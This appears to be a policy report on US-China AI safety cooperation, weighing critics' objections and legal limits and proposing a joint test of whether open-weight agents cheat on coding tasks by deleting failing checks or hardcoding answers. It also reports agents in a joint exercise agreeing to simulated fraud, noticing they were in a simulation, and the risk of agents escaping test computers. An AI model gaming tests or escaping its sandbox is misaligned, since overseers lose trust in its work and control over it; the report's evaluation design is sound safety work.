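RAND accepts that the United States has an interest in safer Chinese AI, but warns that safety research could make the danger worse. If joint research made Chinese AI more reliable, China's armed forces might trust it with more tasks, including some for which it was still not good enough, just as a driver with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. American officials similarly feared that if they helped Pakistan control its nuclear weapons better, it would keep the weapons at a higher state of readiness.

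RAND concedes that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these techniques themselves, but points out that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. This is a strong argument against sharing an unpublished method, but it has little force against repeating a published experiment, because publication has already given up any lead.

The argument about brakes is harder to answer, and RAND admits that it applies to some non-technical cooperation too. Partners could avoid military systems, but a more reliable model is more useful to everyone, including soldiers. On the other hand, companies and governments already use AI that is not very reliable, and an accident in China could affect other countries. No one has measured which effect is larger.

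RAND would rather talk about risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting. Much of this is what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, so RAND and Bucknall disagree less than they seem to. The United States might also learn from Chinese officials, who had practical experience with incident reporting because all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it when RAND wrote.

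Other critics object more to working with China than to the research itself. Writing in Force Distance Times, de la Bruyère and Picarsic predict that Beijing would offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for American technology and data. They expect it would then sign agreements that hold back American companies, break those agreements, and demand further concessions in return for complying. They note that China voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea, but that in 2022 the G7 and others had to ask it, without success, to stop helping oil products reach the country. They also blame COVID-19 on a Chinese laboratory with American funding, a claim nobody has established.

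More recent events partly support this view. The Decoder reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Kimmel adds that either government might want talks mainly to look responsible or to delay binding rules, and that Xi may partly mean technology free from foreign control when he calls for "controllable" AI.

These are good reasons to distrust a promise that nobody can check, such as a secret limit on training. They matter less for an experiment that both sides can repeat. If a Chinese team made up its results for Qwen, the American team would get different ones when it repeated the experiment. It could then end the project and would have lost some time. The United States would not need to relax its chip controls or hand over data in return. De la Bruyère and Picarsic write that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed",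 and a small project with checkable results would give China one way to earn it.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued in *China Daily* that the United States and China don't need the same laws to do joint research, report incidents or test each other's models by trying to make them misbehave, according to ITIF's summary. He is right, but his argument addresses only worries about different political systems and leaves open whether either side would act in bad faith.

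Some critics would reject even a project that leaked nothing. An article in Just Security argues that the United States should test Chinese open-weight models and also take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". To someone who wants that, a safer Chinese model is a stronger competitor, so no choice of topic would make a joint project acceptable. But the article also reports that a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and online scams. Criminals anywhere can use such a model against Americans, so the United States would benefit if DeepSeek learned to make it refuse.

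### A joint frontier laboratory

The most ambitious proposal would reverse the argument about leaks by having the two countries develop AI together. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek, to form "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI funding into it to keep it the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without computers to run it on.

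Goldstein and Salib want to prevent a race in which the country that falls behind might attack before its rival becomes too strong. They don't think the two countries could agree to give up advanced AI, because it promises too many civilian benefits. Each country could share its best model, since models are easy to copy, but neither could be sure that the other wasn't keeping a better one secret. They argue that a joint laboratory would remove this fear if it were always ahead. They also expect a joint laboratory to take more care over safety than two countries racing each other.

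The joint project that Goldstein and Salib propose is the riskiest imaginable by the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, because its purpose is to advance AI and give the rival the results. Goldstein and Salib even welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers. Past cooperation is not encouraging either. American participants in the Clean Energy Research Center rarely shared the know-how they already owned, even though they were working on things like batteries and window seals. The United States would also have to give China an equal share of the computing power it now tries to keep from China.

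Each country might also fear again that the other would take what its researchers had learned at OpenSeek and secretly train a better model at home. Neither would feel safe unless it could detect a large training run in a hidden data centre, and nobody has yet shown that rivals can do this reliably. Even supporters of a joint laboratory would therefore need progress on verification first.

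## How a joint evaluation could be run

Government institutes from several countries already test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their experience is the best guide to how an American or British team could test models with a Chinese one. China was not a founding member in 2024, and no Chinese institute took part in the network's first three joint tests.

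### The network's joint tests

The institutes began in November 2024 by testing Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported that small differences in method could affect the results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that the second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, which can plan a task and use tools such as email to carry it out. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail and focuses more on how to test agents than on the models' scores.

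One part of that exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to transfer stolen funds. Singapore ran the main tests and sent the records to the other institutes, whose staff graded them in languages they knew. Of the two models tested, the larger behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller in about 23 per cent.

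Two further models graded the same records. One disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. For example, some agents started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People graded this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the task, but some model graders passed it. The model graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. If an American and a Chinese team relied on a model to grade their results, they might find a difference between English and Chinese that came only from the grader.

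People also disagreed with each other and could not always settle whether a task was harmful, for instance whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the other part of the exercise. They gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles had the largest effect on the results. Most changes, including adding instructions to reason step by step and removing one of the agent's tools, made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could use also had very little effect.

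The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. One model solved fewer puzzles at high temperatures, while the other did about as well, perhaps because two of its other settings excluded unlikely words. When the Korean institute varied the temperature in the fraud and leakage tests, it found no significant effect. Small differences in method therefore often don't matter, but two teams can't easily tell beforehand which ones will, so it is safer to use the same method in every detail.

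Singapore and South Korea have since run a two-country test, the closest precedent in form. They tested whether agents can do ordinary multi-step work without leaking sensitive data (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The Singapore institute later reported (2026) that agents had struggled with this in the network's exercise even when nobody was attacking them, because they may not understand which data are sensitive. The two institutes took one puzzling result from a large exercise and studied it more closely. An American and a Chinese team could choose their subject the same way.

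### What the law allows

American export controls would probably not stop a test of open-weight models if the teams planned it carefully. Giving controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. But the controls exempt the results of fundamental research and information that is already public. Research counts as fundamental if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. British rules have similar exemptions.

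The American exemption covers the results of the research, but not controlled technology brought into it, such as a company's unpublished software. The research could also lose the exemption if the contract let either side veto publication. The partners could still agree to delay publication briefly to check for confidential material.

A team also has to check whom it is working with. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check their partners against sanctions lists and to consult the Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software. The United States added Zhipu AI to its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts what Americans may supply to the company, but it does not forbid them to download its models or send it published papers. A cautious university might still refuse a joint project with a listed company, so choosing another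 partner would be simpler.

Whether the restrictions apply can also depend on who owns the partner. The Chinese trade scholar Cui explains in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that in September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended them to any company in which listed companies together hold at least half the shares. The department suspended the rule for a year that November, so a team would need to find out whether it applies again.

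Chinese law requires a security assessment before an organisation sends "important data" abroad, and the term can be broad. Rules from March 2024 exempt data produced in academic cooperation if they contain no important data or personal information. The United States has restricted transfers of large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to China since April 2025. Records of an AI agent repairing software for an invented company should satisfy both countries' rules, as long as the company's files contain no real customers' data.

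On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), gave the public until 15 November to comment. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, stating the recipient, purpose and expected value. This applies even to exports they have already begun.

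Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. According to Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson also promised automatic licences for AI technology that exporters release as open source, use in joint research with foreign resources or contribute to international standards. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a programming interface would not, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported.

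These exemptions suit a joint test of open-weight models quite well. But Chinese law defines an export broadly. *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that the definition includes technology transferred through technical cooperation, and that exporters must register contracts even for unrestricted technology. A Chinese lawyer should confirm before the work starts that the test software and records are public or unrestricted.

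Funding may be a bigger obstacle than export law, because a rule the White House budget office has proposed would leave the American team dependent on foundations.

### A test of cheating

A good first test would measure how often a model cheats on its task. If someone asks an agent to repair a program and supplies ten checks it should pass once repaired, the agent might cheat by deleting the checks that fail, or by writing a program that recognises those ten checks and gives the expected answers but works for nothing else. Developers in both countries want to prevent this because customers don't want to pay for a fake repair, and the teams can study it without discussing weapons or politics.

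The teams would start by choosing two open-weight models with similar abilities, one from each country, such as a Qwen and a Llama model. Both teams would download both models, compare the files' digital fingerprints to check that their copies match, and run the models on their own computers.

Each team would then write 25 scenarios to a shared specification. Every scenario needs an honest solution that the models can usually find, an easy way to cheat and a plain instruction not to cheat. Testers learn little about a model's honesty from a task it can't do, and in the network's exercise, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English, sometimes because of faulty tools.

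Before the first run, the teams would sign a protocol that fixes:

- the exact version of each model and of the software that runs it
- the temperature and other settings, and how much text the agent may use
- the instructions and tools the agent gets
- the number of runs, and which technical faults justify discarding one
- what counts as cheating, with examples, and who grades the runs
- the calculation they will use to compare their results.

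The evaluators should write the first scenarios in English only. Translators in the network's exercise sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that went with it, which could make the tool fail. The evaluators could add a Chinese version once the English one works.

The scenarios should also look like real work, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. In the network's exercise, an imitation of GitHub, the platform where programmers share code, did not accept ordinary GitHub search commands, and agents kept trying to use them. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One agreed to create a false identity but added that people should use such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

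During the test, the teams would hide their results from each other, as the Daya Bay physicists hid some of their own numbers from themselves. Software would record every run, and each team would send the other an encrypted copy of its records at the end of the day. A third party that both sides accept, perhaps Singapore's institute, would hold the keys and release them once both teams had submitted their grades. This would prevent either team from adjusting its grades to match the other's. Neither could quietly drop an embarrassing run, because its partner would already have a copy.

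Each team would run its own 25 scenarios, then swap and run the other team's 25. Once the teams had the keys, each would grade a random sample of the other's runs without seeing the original grades.

The two teams should not be too impressed by a high rate of agreement, because much of it could be due to chance. If each team independently labelled a random fifth of the runs as cheating, they would still agree on 68 per cent of them, with both saying "honest" on 64 per cent and "cheating" on 4 per cent. A target of 90 per cent agreement would be more convincing.

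Finally, the teams would publish the scenarios, the records and both sets of results on a date set in the protocol, whatever they found. This would support their claim to the export exemption and let other researchers check the work. But developers could train later models on the published scenarios, so a second test would need new scenarios.

Either side could download both models and do most of this alone. They would work together to find out whether competent teams in rival countries get the same results and, if not, why. Officials would want to know this before relying on the other country's tests of a more dangerous model.

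### Subjects to leave out

Even a test of cheating could create some of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe if the teams chose the wrong scenarios. The teams should leave out scenarios about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because the questions themselves can be sensitive. China's draft list would also ban the export of some technology for working with disease-causing microbes.

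Cyberattacks are a poor subject for similar reasons. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, and would require a licence for technology that helps people find software flaws. The licence requirement could affect the repair of open-source software, one of the more promising topics in Kimmel's poll. Such a project might qualify for an automatic licence as joint research, but it would be a more complicated place to start.

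For the same reason, the teams should exclude scenarios in which an agent can cheat only by breaking through a computer's defences. Deleting a failed check takes no special skill, but a record of an agent escaping from its test computer could teach an attacker something, and the escape itself could do harm. The test computers should have no connection to the internet, because of what OpenAI's agents have already done with one at Hugging Face.

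Military systems and public infrastructure are also unsuitable settings. According to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government work. It would do the same for large models trained on key sensitive national data. A fictional setting, such as a bookshop with a broken ordering system, would avoid these problems.

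### Is a six-point gap real?

Suppose both teams test the same Qwen model, each on its own 25 scenarios, and run each scenario 20 times. That makes 500 runs per team. The American team finds cheating in 20 per cent of its runs and the Chinese team in 26 per cent. Chance alone would produce some difference, and the standard error indicates roughly how much. If all the runs were independent, it would be:

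standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 500) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

The gap of 6 points is more than twice this. If the true rates were equal, a gap that big would occur by chance only about one time in 40, so the teams would have good reason to think the difference was real.

But runs of the same scenario are not independent. If a scenario makes cheating tempting, the model will tend to cheat in many of its 20 runs, and the twentieth run then adds less information than a run of a new scenario would. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

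design effect = 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation between runs of the same scenario

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. This multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.9, about 1.7, raising it to 4.5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more nearly one time in five, so the teams could not rule out chance as the explanation.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption and may be too low. On one set of 79 hacking puzzles in the network's exercise, one model had mixed results across repeated attempts on 57 per cent of the puzzles, and the other on 49 per cent. Each model always succeeded or always failed on the rest, which suggests a much higher correlation. Solving puzzles is different from cheating, so the teams should calculate the correlation from their own data. If it were 0.5, the standard error would be 8.6 points.

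Writing new scenarios reduces the error much more than repeating the old ones. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and the same cheating rates as before.

| Scenarios per team | Runs of each | Total runs per team | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.1 points |

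The teams would get a better answer from 100 scenarios run five times each than from 25 scenarios run 40 times each, and would need half as many runs. This agrees with Seah and colleagues' finding that the uncertainty in their success rates fell over the first five attempts at each puzzle and then levelled off. However, people need time to write new scenarios, while a computer can repeat an old one overnight.

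The teams can also improve the comparison by running the same scenarios. With separate sets, one team may simply have written more tempting scenarios than the other. If both run the same 25, this affects both results about equally and cancels out when they subtract one from the other. Only the randomness of individual runs remains:

standard error = √((1 − 0.1) × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74) / 500) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

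A gap of 6 points would then be hard to explain by chance. The formula assumes that any difference between the teams' methods affects all scenarios in much the same way. The teams can avoid that assumption by calculating the gap for each scenario, then dividing the standard deviation of the 25 gaps by 5, the square root of 25.

Swapping scenarios would also help the teams find out why their results differed. If both teams got the same result on each set but the rates differed between the sets, they had probably understood the specification differently when writing the scenarios. If the teams got different results on the same set, they had run or graded it differently.

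Grading errors alone could produce a gap this large. If the true rate is 20 per cent, a grader who catches every case but also mislabels 7.5 per cent of the honest runs will report 26 per cent. In 500 runs, that is 30 mistakes. The teams could look up those runs in the records and decide who was right.

### From open models to closed ones

If the first test went well, the teams could move on to closed models, whose parameters the developers keep secret. Testing these models would require stricter checks at each stage. The numbers in this table are suggestions that the partners would have to negotiate before starting.

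| Stage | What happens | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Both teams test both models | Results on the same scenarios are within 5 points or the teams can explain the gap, and graders agree on 90 per cent of runs |
| Closed models | Each country's testers examine a model from their own country, using new joint scenarios | Both sides have published two rounds of results, including unflattering ones |
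| Verified claims | Each side's testers run scenarios written by the other, while an observer from a third country watches | Both sides accept the observer's report |

In the second stage, each side would test its own models because companies are unlikely to give their parameters to a rival's testers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not even offer their models to customers in China. Under the Chinese draft, an American team could still test some closed Chinese models through a programming interface, but the developer would see the questions.

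This stage could give officials something concrete to discuss if they exchange testing methods, as Bessent said he expected. But each side would have to take the other's results largely on trust, and each would have a reason to make its own models look good.

Verification would reduce the need for trust. Suppose an American company claims that its model cheats in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. A Chinese team writes new scenarios and gives them to an observer in a sealed file. American testers open the file in front of the observer and run the scenarios immediately, so the company has no time to train the model on them. The observer records the model's fingerprint, settings and filters.

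The observer would later have to check whether the public was using the system that had been tested. Huawei's British inspectors worked on the same problem for years. To support a claim that the model cheats in less than 1 per cent of runs, the testers would also need about 300 independent runs with no cheating. A model that cheats in 1 per cent of runs would pass such a test only about 5 per cent of the time. The testers would need more runs if they repeated scenarios, because those runs would not be fully independent.

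The partners should also agree on what would stop the work. Either team leader should be able to halt it alone, but restarting it should require both. These events would justify a halt:

- An agent tries to get out of its test computer. The person on duty stops all runs and tells the other team within 24 hours.
- A run reveals a dangerous ability, such as a new way to attack common software. The third party keeps that record locked, and the team tells the model's developer and the software's owner first.
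- A team fails to send its daily records and does not supply them within a week.
- A model's fingerprint no longer matches the one in the protocol.
- A new law or sanction forbids the exchange. Both teams keep the records they already have and publish what they lawfully can.

The governments' incident channel is unfinished, so the teams could not rely on it to pass on an urgent warning. Each team should name two people the other can call at any hour, and test the numbers before the first run.
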